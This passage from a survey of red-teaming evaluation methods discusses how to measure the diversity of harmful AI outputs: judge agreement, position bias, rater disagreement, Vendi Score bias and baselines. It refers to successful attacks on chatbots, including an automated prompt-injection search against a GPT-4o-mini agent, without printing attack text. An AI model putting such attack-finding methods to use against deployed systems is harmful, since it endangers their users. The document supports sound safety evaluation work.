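The size of InfoMatch's advantage is uncertain because there were only 90 pairs. But even BLEU, the word-overlap measure, correlated better with meaning (0.538) than whole-response embeddings did. This may be because answers to the same question share a topic and differ in details, and embeddings represent topic better than details. Red-teamers face the same situation when they compare many outputs for one attack.

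In one pair, both responses explained what a linear graph is. One correctly stated that the graph's endpoints have a single connection, while the other stated that every point has two, which contradicted its own example. Their embedding similarity was 0.852, but raters scored their similarity at an average of 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 for form.

Embedding similarity had no significant correlation with rated similarity of form (0.140). The best predictor of the form ratings was whether both responses used lists or neither did (0.590). Embeddings largely ignore formatting, which is useful for most red teaming because putting a harmful answer in a bulleted list doesn't make it less harmful.

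Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the raters were paying attention. When two responses were identical, 46 of 48 ratings were a 5 and the other two were a 4. When raters saw a pair again with the responses swapped, they never changed a rating by more than one point. Raters agreed less with one another than with their own earlier ratings, especially on meaning.

### Comparing sets of images on a named attribute

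People find it hard to say which of two sets is more diverse unless they are told which attribute to compare. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, using images whose variation they controlled. For example, a set of eight roses of different colours is more diverse than a set of eight red flowers of different species in colour, but not in species.

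Raters could answer that the left set was more diverse, that the right set was, that the two were equal, or that they couldn't tell. The share of expected answers depended heavily on the question:

| Question | Sets of 4 images | Sets of 8 images |
|---|---|---|
| Which set is more diverse? | 30.0% | 26.7% |
| Which set is more diverse in the named attribute? | 82.5% | 53.3% |

When raters also had to count the different values of the attribute in each set before answering, accuracy for sets of eight rose to 77.9%.

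When no attribute is named, someone who looks at species instead of colour will reasonably choose the red flowers, which the researchers counted as wrong. The low scores therefore don't mean that people are bad at seeing diversity. Naming the attribute helps because it leaves only one defensible answer. Counting helps because eight images are hard to compare at a glance.

The same ambiguity would arise if a red-teamer asked which of two sets of violent images is more diverse. One rater might consider the type of violence, another the victims and a third the artistic style. To find out whether an image generator shows violence against only one group of people, the red-teamer should name the victims' group as the attribute.

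Albuquerque and colleagues then used the counting version to compare five image generators on 86 combinations of a concept and an attribute, such as the colour of an apple or the material of a coffee cup. Each generator made 20 images per concept, which the researchers combined into ten sets of eight. Five people judged each pair of sets, and the researchers collected 24,591 annotations across the whole study.

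For each pair of generators, the researchers took the most common answer for every comparison, determined the winner for each concept, and tested whether one generator won significantly more than half of the concepts. With 86 concepts and no ties, significance requires at least 53 wins. No generator was significantly more diverse than Imagen 3 or Flux 1.1. Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2 were not significantly more diverse than any other generator.

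These judgements were also used to test the Vendi Score. With various image encoders, the set with the higher score was the one the raters considered more diverse about 65% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. Accuracy rose to about 80% for the quarter of comparisons in which the raters' counts differed by more than four. The score was not good at identifying sets that people considered equally diverse, whichever encoder was used. The Vendi Score is therefore a reasonable guide to large differences in diversity between image sets but a poor guide to small ones.

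Some of the encoders also accept text, so the researchers tried prompting them with questions about the attribute to consider. This did not consistently help, and overall the questions worked no better than an unrelated one about where the Eiffel Tower is, which suggests that the encoders made little use of the text. A judge that can follow instructions may be more useful. On the controlled images, Gemini 2.5 Flash was more accurate than the human raters, although that test covered only ten combinations of concept and attribute.

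### Functional differences that depend on the task

For text, the respect in which outputs should differ often follows from the user's request. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, build on the idea of functional equivalence but define it separately for eight types of task. Some of the definitions are:

| Task | Two responses differ if they have |
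|---|---|
| Factual question with one correct answer | Different answers |
| Maths problem | Different strategies for reaching the solution |
| Creative writing | Different key elements, such as genre, tone or theme |
| Advice or opinion | Different viewpoints |

A judge receives the definition for the task, the request and two responses, and decides whether the responses are equivalent. To count the distinct responses in a set, the researchers link every equivalent pair and count the resulting groups.

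Whether diversity is desirable also depends on the type of task. Ten different poems are welcome, but if ten responses each give a different maximum dose for a medicine, at least nine are wrong. Counting distinct responses is then enough to detect the failure.

To check the definitions, the researchers had 22 people label 105 pairs of responses as the same or different. Half of the people saw the definition for the task, and the other half decided for themselves whether a user would find the difference meaningful. The two groups' majority votes had a correlation of 0.90, so the definitions mostly match what people already consider a meaningful difference.

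The researchers then compared automatic measures with the votes of the people who had not seen the definitions:

| Measure | All tasks | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet as judge | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Embedding distance | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Word overlap | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| NoveltyBench's trained judge | 0.60 | 0.66 |

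Judges with task definitions did best overall, but much of their lead came from simple cases, such as whether two responses name the same book. On creative writing, embeddings did better than two of the three judges. Each type of task had only 15 pairs, so one or two different votes could change that order.

A red-teamer could write similar definitions for types of failure, although Jain and colleagues did not study red teaming. For example, two leaks might count as different if they reveal different types of data, and two false medical claims might count as different if they would lead a patient to act differently.

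### Judges in place of raters

Human judgements are too expensive for most campaigns, so researchers increasingly use model judges for every design described above. Agreement with people has improved since *Improving Diversity of Commonsense Generation by Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* (2024) reported only moderate agreement between GPT-3.5 and human raters on the diversity of sets of six sentences. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 89.9% of labels for stories, and people agreed with one another on 91.6%. For labels related to diversity, such as genre and tone, the judge agreed with the combined human judgement slightly more often than people agreed with one another.

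High agreement with people can be misleading if one answer is nearly always right. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), people compared a model trained for diversity with an ordinary one on 18 prompts and favoured the diversity-trained model on 17. A judge agreed with them on most prompts, but a judge that always chose that model would have agreed on 17 without reading the responses. A better test would include equal numbers of sets that people consider more diverse and less diverse.

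Judges agree only partly with automatic measures. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared diversity scores from a judge, embeddings and word overlap on 5,809 sets of ten responses. The three scores agreed moderately on which generation methods were more diverse, and less well on individual sets. The word-overlap score was already close to its maximum for sets the judge rated 2 or 3 out of 5, while embedding distance kept rising up to 5. Word overlap would therefore be of little use for distinguishing a fairly varied set of failures from a very varied one.

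### Effects of presentation order

A judge's answer can depend on which item comes first. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, asked GPT-4o which of two sets of sentences was more diverse. It chose the second set 87.0% of the time, even though the order was random. They therefore had it rate each set from 1 to 5, repeated this five times, and compared the averages. The resulting choices matched those of five trained human annotators 80.6% of the time on average.

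Studies of judgements about which answer is *better* have found similar problems. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reversed the order of 1,120 pairs of answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged 25.3% of pairs inconsistently, Qwen3-4B 44.4% and Llama-3-8B 76.2%. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), the winner changed in 55.4% of pairs across several judges.

A little algebra shows why a rate above 50% points to an effect of order. If a judge prefers one answer and picks it with probability p each time, whatever the order, two independent judgements will disagree with probability

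2p(1 − p),

which is never more than 0.5. If the judge instead ignores the content and picks whichever answer comes first with probability q, the winner will change with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

This is 0.79 for q = 0.88, and the Gemma judge in *Who Judges Matters* chose the first position about 88% of the time. A rate below 50% doesn't rule out an effect of order, because either random errors or a mild position bias can produce it.

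Similarity ratings can also depend on the order in which two items are compared. In a classic experiment, Tversky and Gati found that people considered North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea. In *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with eight language models and found the human pattern in only about a tenth of 96 combinations of model, wording and temperature. Chance alone would produce about five significant results in that many tests, so this is weak evidence of a human-like bias. When a single prompt asked for ratings in both orders, some models always gave the same rating twice.

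The usual remedy for position bias is to ask in both orders and average the answers, which doubles the number of judgements from 45 to 90 for a matrix of ten outputs. Averaging cancels the bias, but it doesn't recover information that the judge never used. If a judge almost always picks the first set, the average will be close to a tie even when one set is clearly more diverse. A red-teamer who sees many such ties should replace the judge or have it score each set separately.

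## Disagreement among raters

Raters in red teaming who follow the same instructions can still disagree about whether an output is harmful and whether two outputs are alike. The first judgment determines which outputs count as failures, and the second determines how diverse those failures appear to be. A diversity score based on a single agreed label for each output or pair hides both kinds of disagreement.

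### Agreement statistics

The share of items on which two raters agree can be misleading, because raters who guess also agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if both raters assigned labels at random, each in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

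Kappa is often low when few attacks succeed, even if raters agree on most outputs. Suppose two raters each call 5 of 100 outputs harmful, but only 2 of these are the same. They agree on 94 outputs. Chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, so kappa is 0.035/0.095 = 0.37. If each rater had called 50 outputs harmful and they had agreed on 94, kappa would be 0.88.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters by averaging agreement over all pairs of raters. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

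α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Krippendorff's alpha allows for missing ratings and can treat a 4 and a 5 as closer than a 1 and a 5. Fleiss' kappa treats all disagreements as equal, so it is often lower on rating scales. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a test of a chatbot for students, the same ratings had an alpha of 0.894 and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.848.

There is no single standard for good agreement among raters. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) calls an alpha of 0.68 only tentatively acceptable, while *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) calls a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 substantial.

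### What a low value can mean

Low agreement may mean that the raters were careless, that the question was vague, or that they understood the question and held different views. The agreement statistic alone can't distinguish these causes, but further tests can help.

One way to test for carelessness is to ask raters the same questions again. Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) asked raters 25 questions about each of many chatbot conversations, then repeated the questions four months later, in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*. Of the 19 people who took part both times, 11 contradicted themselves at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. Ten contradictions are few among thousands of answers, but 3,199 suggest that some of the disagreement was noise.

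Rewriting a vague question can reduce disagreement. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, labelled political texts from 14 earlier studies. For one task they added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and alpha among the three authors rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. More agreement isn't always an improvement, because a rule that counts every unclear output as harmless would also raise alpha but would hide the outputs that most need a second look.

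Real differences of view among raters are harder to establish. One sign of them is that raters from the same background agree with one another more than with everyone else. Researchers have tested for this mainly in judgements of harm.

### How one contested output changes the score

Suppose three raters judge the ten harmful outputs from the earlier example (six insults, three leaked phone numbers and one false medical claim). All three recognize the insults and phone numbers as harmful, but only one, a nurse, recognizes the medical claim as harmful. A majority vote drops the claim, so the developer never hears about it. The remaining groups of 6 and 3 have an effective number, measured by the Vendi Score, of 1.89, down from 2.45.

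Agreement statistics could be high even though the diversity score depends on which rater's labels are used. If these ten outputs came from a test of 1,000 and the raters agreed that the other 990 were harmless, Fleiss' kappa would be 0.96, which is almost perfect agreement.

### Evidence on judgements of harm

Raters tend to disagree about the outputs that matter for a diversity score. Wan and colleagues applied their eight automatic methods to 1,040 outputs from two models. All eight rejected 918 outputs and accepted 10. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 that a human rater had labelled as successful attacks. A red-teamer would measure the diversity of 10 outputs if all eight methods had to accept an output, but 122 if one was enough.

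The errors also affected some kinds of harm more than others. HarmBench's classifier missed 16 of the 26 human-labelled successes against Llama-3, and 14 of these were replies to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. A diversity score based on its labels would include very little misinformation. Wan and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to different criteria, since some methods count any output that isn't a refusal, while others require that the output could plausibly cause harm. Their own labels came from one person, who could not always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false.

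Stronger judges also disagree. In *X-AgentRed* (2026), a red-teaming study of AI agents, Claude Opus 5 found harm in 46.0% of scenarios with GPT-5.6 Sol as the target, while a GPT-5.6 judge found it in 23.6%. Both found harm in 19.6%, which works out to a Cohen's kappa of only 0.37. In a few scenarios, both judges found harm but chose no failure category in common.

*DICES Dataset* (2023) describes DICES, a collection of safety ratings for 1,340 chatbot conversations. Research on whether raters' differences are related to their backgrounds grew out of this dataset. In a related experiment by Aroyo and colleagues, 40 people from India and the United States rated each of 990 conversations. American raters agreed with one another more than Indian raters did, and women agreed with one another more than men did.

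Raters split almost evenly on about a quarter of the conversations, with 15 to 25 votes on each side. Small panels can easily miss such a split. If 40% of people consider an output unsafe, three random raters will be unanimous 28% of the time, and a majority of them will call it unsafe 35% of the time.

*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) extended this to images, comparing the public with experts trained in safety policy. A quarter of the images were rated safe by most experts but unsafe by the public raters. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the public rated harm to themselves and harm to others separately, and the researchers used the higher rating.

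Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) released the full DIVE dataset in *Whose View of Safety?*. In it, 637 people from 30 groups, defined by age, gender and ethnicity, rated 1,000 images with their prompts. Reliability among raters was only 0.24, but the researchers had deliberately chosen images that divided the policy experts, so agreement on ordinary outputs would probably be higher.

The average differences between groups were small. A random Black rater gave a higher harm score than a random White rater with a probability of 0.57, and a random woman gave a higher score than a random man with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. But the differences were concentrated in one kind of harm. Of the 450 images in the bias category, simulated five-person panels of South Asian, Latino and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 that panels of everyone else would pass. The policy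 experts and two automatic safety classifiers also missed many bias cases. A red-teamer who relied on any of these could conclude that an image generator rarely produces stereotypes.

How much raters disagree can also depend on the target model. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that raters generally agreed well about harm, but their ratings varied more for GPT-5 and several Claude Sonnet models than for GPT-4o. Adding a rater may therefore change the results much more for one target model than for another.

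### How disagreement about similarity changes the count

Suppose a chatbot gives three pieces of dangerous advice. Output A recommends ten times the safe dose of paracetamol, B recommends ten times the safe dose of ibuprofen, and C recommends ibuprofen to someone whose other medicine makes it dangerous. Three raters sort them:

| Rater | Sorts by | Groups | Kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Subject | A, B and C together | 1 |
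| 2 | Type of error | A and B together, C alone | 2 |
| 3 | Drug | A alone, B and C together | 2 |

Two of the three raters judge A similar to B, and two judge B similar to C, but only one judges A similar to C. The majority's view is therefore inconsistent, even though each rater's view is consistent.

The number of kinds now depends on the grouping rule. The red-teamer can link every pair that most raters consider alike and count the connected groups, as Jain and colleagues do with a judge's answers. This gives one kind. If every pair within a group has to match, there are two kinds, and B could go with either A or C. More raters wouldn't necessarily help, because a hundred raters divided in the same proportions would produce the same result.

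### Evidence on judgements of similarity

In their 2025 study of sentence diversity, Zhang and colleagues asked five annotators with linguistic training which of two sets was more diverse. On 70 pairs of sets, Fleiss' kappa was 0.45. With two options, this means that two annotators agreed about 73% of the time, or somewhat more if they tended to favour one side, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* reports that people agreed on 84.8% of diversity labels (genre, tone and style) and 96.7% of quality labels, such as whether a story was complete. The researchers attribute the gap to genre, tone and style being more subjective. But these percentages aren't corrected for chance agreement, and correcting them with a statistic such as kappa could reverse the order. The 80.6% agreement on genre would give a kappa of 0.78 if all nine genres were equally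 common. The 97.0% agreement on coherence would give a kappa of only 0.23 if the raters called 98% of the stories coherent.

People agree even less on hard cases. *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) cites an alpha of 0.33 for human judgements of which stories are similar, on a benchmark that kept only difficult comparisons. More specific questions seem to raise agreement. In *GENIE* (2026), annotators compared texts one feature at a time, such as setting or perspective, and agreement was moderately high for every feature. A red-teamer could likewise ask raters separately whether two harmful outputs share a victim, a method or a consequence.

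### Where judges disagree

Disagreement between judges can help locate the difficult outputs. Nakamura and colleagues had 13 language models label the same political texts as human coders, and measured the models' disagreement on each text with the Gini-Simpson index. For two possible labels, the index runs from 0 when all models agree to 0.5 when they are evenly split, and is about 0.25 when two of the 13 models dissent. In the seven studies where the human coders agreed most, the index averaged 0.075 for texts on which the coders were unanimous and 0.250 for texts that divided them. In the other seven studies, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239.

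Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a model's disagreement with a person is often a sign of an ambiguous text or rule, not a mistake by the model. This seems reasonable for their texts but doesn't hold everywhere. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated chatbot responses with an average correlation of 0.967 between raters, so human disagreement could not explain the differences between people and model judges.

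In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five raters agreed on only about a quarter of the items. Judges did better on items with more human agreement. A judge that scores well on clear cases may therefore be much less reliable on the contested outputs that decide a diversity score.

Agreement among automatic methods does not mean that people agree. In the image study by Rastogi and colleagues, the policy experts and both classifiers all passed 307 of the 450 images in the bias category, but the public raters saw harm in many of the images they passed. Several judges can share a blind spot, and a reviewer who reads only the outputs they disagree on would miss it.

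### Ways to combine the raters' answers

The results for the two worked examples depend on how the red-teamer combines the answers. All the figures in this table are Vendi Scores.

| Method | Contested medical claim | Three pieces of dangerous advice |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1.89 | 1 or 1.89, depending on the grouping rule |
| Mean | 2.16 | 2.15 |
| One score per rater | 1.89, 1.89 and 2.45 | 1, 1.89 and 1.89 |

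Majority vote is simple and protects the result from one careless rater. It also removes any failure that only a minority of raters notice, such as one that requires medical knowledge or familiarity with a particular stereotype to recognize.

The mean keeps minority views but gives them less weight. In the first example, the medical claim counts as a third of an output. In the second, the red-teamer averages the raters' similarity matrices, which gives A and B a similarity of 2/3. The resulting score of 2.15 is higher than any individual rater's score, because averaging counts disagreement between raters as variety among outputs. The mean is therefore a poor choice for similarity judgements when raters use different criteria.

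Another option is to keep the full distribution of answers, such as "one of three raters called this harmful". The red-teamer can then pick one rater's label at random for each output, compute the score, and repeat this many times. This works even if no one has rated everything, as in DIVE, where each person rated about 50 of the 1,000 images. But random picks mix labels from different raters, so they don't preserve each rater's pattern of answers. Suppose only one of three raters, a nurse, considered five medical claims harmful. At least one of those claims would be labeled harmful in about 87% of the repetitions, although the other two raters considered none of them harmful.

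A red-teamer can also model the raters, by estimating how strict each person or group tends to be or by asking a language model to imitate them. Imitation has worked poorly so far. When Rastogi and colleagues told a small Google model the rater's age, gender and ethnicity, the correlation between its ratings and human ones rose from 0.02 to 0.23. A larger model would probably do better, but simulated raters may also agree with each other too much. In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*, agreement among simulated readers based on a single model reached an alpha of up to 0.73, compared with 0.33 among people.

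The most informative option is usually to recompute the score with each rater's own labels and report the range, which is 1.89 to 2.45 for the contested medical claim. This keeps each rater's criteria intact and shows how much the conclusion depends on who did the rating. It requires every rater to label the whole set. A single careless rater can also set one end of the range, so it helps to report the individual scores as well.

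Nakamura and colleagues' method for averages gives a range for the attack success rate without needing separate scores from each rater. The lower bound counts every ambiguous output as harmless, and the upper bound counts them all as harmful. If every output on which Wan and colleagues' eight methods disagreed counted as ambiguous, the attack success rate would lie between 1.0% and 11.7%. That range is probably too wide, since some of the methods made plain errors, such as flagging refusals.

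The same shortcut doesn't work for diversity, because an extra output can raise or lower the score. Adding the contested medical claim raises the Vendi Score, but adding a seventh insult to the ten outputs lowers it from 2.45 to 2.36. With ten contested outputs, there are 1,024 possible sets to score. It may be quicker to read the contested outputs and check whether any is a kind of failure missing from the rest of the set.

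## The choice of comparison set

Even when raters agree completely, a diversity score depends on which outputs the red-teamer compares with each other, so the same ten outputs can look identical or almost entirely different.

### Within one prompt or across all prompts

Suppose a red-teamer sends each of five prompts twice. Each prompt produces the same output both times, and outputs for different prompts have nothing in common, so they are at distance 1. The mean distance within prompts is 0. If the red-teamer pools all ten outputs, 5 of the 45 pairs are at distance 0 and 40 are at distance 1, so the mean is 40/45, or about 0.89.

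The score within prompts can also be the higher of the two, for example when each of the five prompts draws the same two outputs, an insult and a leaked phone number.

| Outputs | Mean distance within prompts | Mean distance, pooled | Vendi Score within prompts | Vendi Score, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different failure for each prompt, repeated once | 0 | 0.89 | 1 | 5 |
| The same two failures for every prompt | 1 | 0.56 | 2 | 2 |

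The score within prompts shows how much the model's behaviour varies when the input stays the same. The pooled score describes the whole campaign, but it mostly reflects the choice of prompts. With P prompts and m outputs for each,

pooled mean = w × (mean within prompts) + (1 − w) × (mean between prompts), where w = (m − 1) / (Pm − 1).

In the example, w is 1/9. With 100 prompts and 10 outputs each, w falls to 0.009, so a model could start giving the same answer every time it gets a given prompt and the pooled score would barely change. Ecologists have the same problem when they measure species diversity, and they report both the diversity within one field (alpha diversity) and the diversity across a whole region (gamma diversity).

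### Distances within and between models

A red-teamer may also want to know whether different target models fail in the same way. This requires a baseline, because a distance of 0.18 between two models' outputs means little by itself. Qiu and colleagues used two baselines when they compared 18 models on 279 open-ended prompts. One was the average distance between responses from the same model to the same prompt. The other was the average distance between 10,000 random pairs, drawn from all prompts and models. They combined the three distances into a normalised similarity:

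N = (random − between models) / (random − within a model).

N is 1 if responses from different models are as close as responses from one model, and 0 if they are as far apart as random pairs. For embeddings, the distances were 0.101 within a model, 0.176 between models and 0.895 for random pairs. Qiu and colleagues report an N of 0.905, and the rounded distances give (0.895 − 0.176)/(0.895 − 0.101) = 0.906.

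Switching models increases the distance by 74%, from 0.101 to 0.176, so the high N doesn't mean that the models are almost interchangeable. N is high because the random pairs are so far apart, mainly because they answer different prompts. If the outer baseline were 0.30 instead of 0.895, N would be only 0.62 for the same responses.

Other measures gave very different results:

| Measure | Within a model | Between models | Random pairs | N |
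|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-response embeddings | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence matching (InfoMatch) | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Word overlap (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Use of headings | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Use of a stock opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that models say similar things in different words. The lowest values need careful interpretation, though. Whether a response begins with a stock phrase depends mostly on the model and hardly on the prompt, so random pairs are only slightly farther apart than pairs from two models. If the prompt had no influence, N would be slightly negative (−1/17), because about one random pair in 18 would come from a single model. Qiu and colleagues therefore use N to rank measures and report the raw distances with it.

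N can also fall when the distance between models stays the same. If each model became more repetitive, so that the distance within a model dropped from 0.101 to 0.05, N for embeddings would fall from 0.905 to 0.85. Qiu and colleagues avoided this problem by using raw distances to compare 15 models released from 2024 to 2026. Of the 22 measures that changed significantly within models, 17 showed more repetition. Between models, the embedding distance fell by 10.0%, but the sentence-matching distance rose by 9.6%. Whether models have become more alike therefore depends on the measure as well as the baseline.

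### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

A dispute about how repetitive chatbots are centres on the choice of baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compares 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. Responses from one model to one prompt had an average cosine similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while random pairs had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2. Some of the overlap was word for word, and two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social-media page. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may therefore not produce real diversity. The same concern would apply to a red-teamer who uses several models to write attacks.

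*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) argues that random pairs are far too easy a baseline. Responses to one prompt share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they would be more similar to each other than random pairs are, whoever wrote them. The paper argues that a better baseline is the similarity between responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief.

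They identified such pairs in two ways, by clustering embeddings and by having a language model label each response's main idea. The median similarity was 0.72 with clustering and 0.70 with labels, compared with about 0.11 for responses to different prompts. Many of these pairs exceeded the thresholds that Jiang and colleagues had used as signs of repetition:

| Pairs of responses to the same prompt | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
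|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues' pairs, with a sampling method meant to increase variety | 81% | 61% |
| Different clusters | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, according to the labels | 54% | 20% |

A similarity above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two responses contain the same idea. But the table also supports Jiang and colleagues, since their pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that this effect remains. They also found strong repetition in the best-known example, the prompt for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers, but in the responses they shared with Schaeffer and colleagues, 90.2% used the river and only 3.3% used weaving. The two-cluster description was wrong, but the responses were, if anything, more concentrated than it implied.

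The size of the remaining effect is uncertain. Jiang and colleagues' percentages are for one model at a time, while the different-idea pairs came from a pool of 43 models, so part of the gap may be the ordinary difference between comparing outputs within one model and comparing them across models. The stricter baseline also excludes every pair that shares an idea. Even a very varied group of people would produce some such pairs, so the gap doesn't prove that models repeat themselves more than people do. But models may also share a style that makes even their different ideas look alike. That would make the baseline too high and hide some of the repetition.

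A baseline of human responses would settle much of this, since people have compared time to a river for thousands of years, but neither group has one. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses to three prompts, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* calls the random pairs a reference for the scale, "not a matched baseline".

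Another result from Jiang and colleagues shows why a measure needs a reference point at both ends. They took the 50 most similar responses to each prompt and found that these came from about 8 of the 25 models. If the models' responses were completely separate, the 50 would come from 1 model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that 50 responses picked at random would come from about 22. Compared only with 1, a result of 8 suggests a lot of overlap, but compared with both 1 and 22, it looks closer to separation.

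A red-teamer can build a similar baseline from a few dozen pairs of outputs, where both outputs in a pair respond to the same attack but raters consider them different failures. If those pairs have an average similarity of 0.7, a campaign average of 0.75 doesn't indicate much repetition. For an attacker trained to find failures, the same attacker before training is another useful baseline.

Sometimes nobody has measured the natural baseline yet. In *One Tool, One Taste?*, Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026) studied 73 homepages that students built with AI tools for 73 different businesses, and found an effective number of 12.0 designs. Small-business websites resemble one another however people build them, so the researchers say they can't attribute the similarity to AI until they have measured other websites the same way. They do compare the 12.0 with an effective number of 21.6 types of business.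 The comparison is doubtful because the second figure treats a café and a restaurant as wholly different, while the first accounts for partial resemblance between designs.

### The number of outputs

Larger sets tend to have higher Vendi Scores, even when they come from the same source. Suppose a chatbot has ten equally common, wholly different kinds of failure, so its true effective number is 10. A sample of 10 failures will probably repeat some kinds and miss others, and its Vendi Score averages about 6. With 100 failures, the average is about 9.6.

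Statisticians have long known that entropy has this bias. For r kinds and a large sample of n items, the estimate is too low by about

(r − 1) / (2n),

which is 9/200 = 0.045 for ten kinds and 100 failures. Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026), in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, proved that the logarithm of the Vendi Score also rises on average as the sample grows, whatever the similarities between the items. One way to see why is to remove each item from a set in turn. The similarity structure of the full set is the average of the structures of these smaller sets, and the entropy of an average is never lower than the average of the entropies. A particular new item can still lower the score, as a seventh copy of a known insult does.

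The Vendi Score may not level off at any practical sample size. Farnia and colleagues measured it on three large collections of photographs, and it was still rising at 20,000 images, about the largest number for which they could compute it exactly. They used a similarity function that falls off more sharply with distance than cosine similarity does. With cosine similarity, the score can't exceed the number of values in each embedding, so it has to level off eventually.

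Set size affects other scores differently. It does not bias the mean pairwise distance, because the average over a few random pairs has the same expected value as the average over many. Coverage can only rise as outputs are added. Chamfer distance tends to fall, because each output is more likely to have a close neighbour in a larger set.

Differences in sample size make it hard to compare a single model with a pool of models. In one of Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, a measure of how many directions the embeddings spread in was 17.4 within a model and 43.7 for all 15 models together. But each model had 50 responses, while the pool had 750. A set of 50 can't score above 49 on this measure, so part of the difference comes from sample size.

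The simplest solution is to compare random subsets of equal size, as Damianakis and Psounis did for AutoPI. However, the ranking can still depend on the size chosen. For example, one attacker might find four failures equally often, while another finds the same insult 60% of the time and each of 100 rare failures 0.4% of the time. In subsets of two outputs, the first attacker has the higher average Vendi Score (1.75 compared with 1.64). In very large subsets, the second scores 12.4 and the first 4. Plotting the score against the number of outputs shows where the ranking changes. Farnia and colleagues plotted such curves for real and generated images, and the real images were more diverse at every size plotted.

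### Intervals for diversity scores

Any score from a sample should come with an interval that shows how much it might have differed with another sample. The usual method is the bootstrap, in which the analyst draws n items with replacement from the original n, computes the score, and repeats this many times.

The bootstrap gives misleading results for the Vendi Score because it creates duplicates. Ten completely different outputs score 10. A bootstrap set drawn from them contains 6.5 different outputs on average, scores about 6, and reaches 10 only about once in 2,800 draws. The ordinary 95% interval would therefore lie entirely below the actual score. The bias is smaller for the mean pairwise distance, which would average 0.9 instead of 1.

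Boussioux and colleagues rejected the bootstrap for this reason and tried two alternatives on their score of 12.0. The jackknife leaves out one item at a time and scales up the resulting variation:

variance = ((n − 1)/n) × Σ (score without item i − average of those scores)².

This gave a 95% interval from 9.1 to 15.0. For the other method, they drew 66 of the 73 websites at random without replacement, repeated this 1,000 times, and got an interval from 11.0 to 12.8. They report both intervals because neither method is standard for this kind of score.

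The wider interval is probably more realistic. Any two subsets of 66 out of 73 websites are nearly the same, so their scores can't differ much. For a simple average, such subsets vary about a third as much as new samples of 73 would, and the second interval is about a third as wide as the first.

All of these methods treat the items as independent, but attacks derived from the same seed text are not. When items are dependent in this way, the red-teamer can resample whole prompts or seeds with all their outputs. Qiu and colleagues resampled prompts this way. The bootstrap is safe here because they computed distances within each prompt and then averaged, so a prompt drawn twice counted double but its outputs were never compared with their own copies.

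### Variation between random seeds

An interval for one campaign doesn't show how a second run of the same attacker would turn out. The random seed, a number the user sets, determines the many random choices an automated attacker makes. In *Large Empirical Case Study*, Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026) ran a search for prompt injections against an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, using five seeds and two settings. To decide whether two states of the agent were the same, one setting compared only the tools used, and the other also compared the user's messages.

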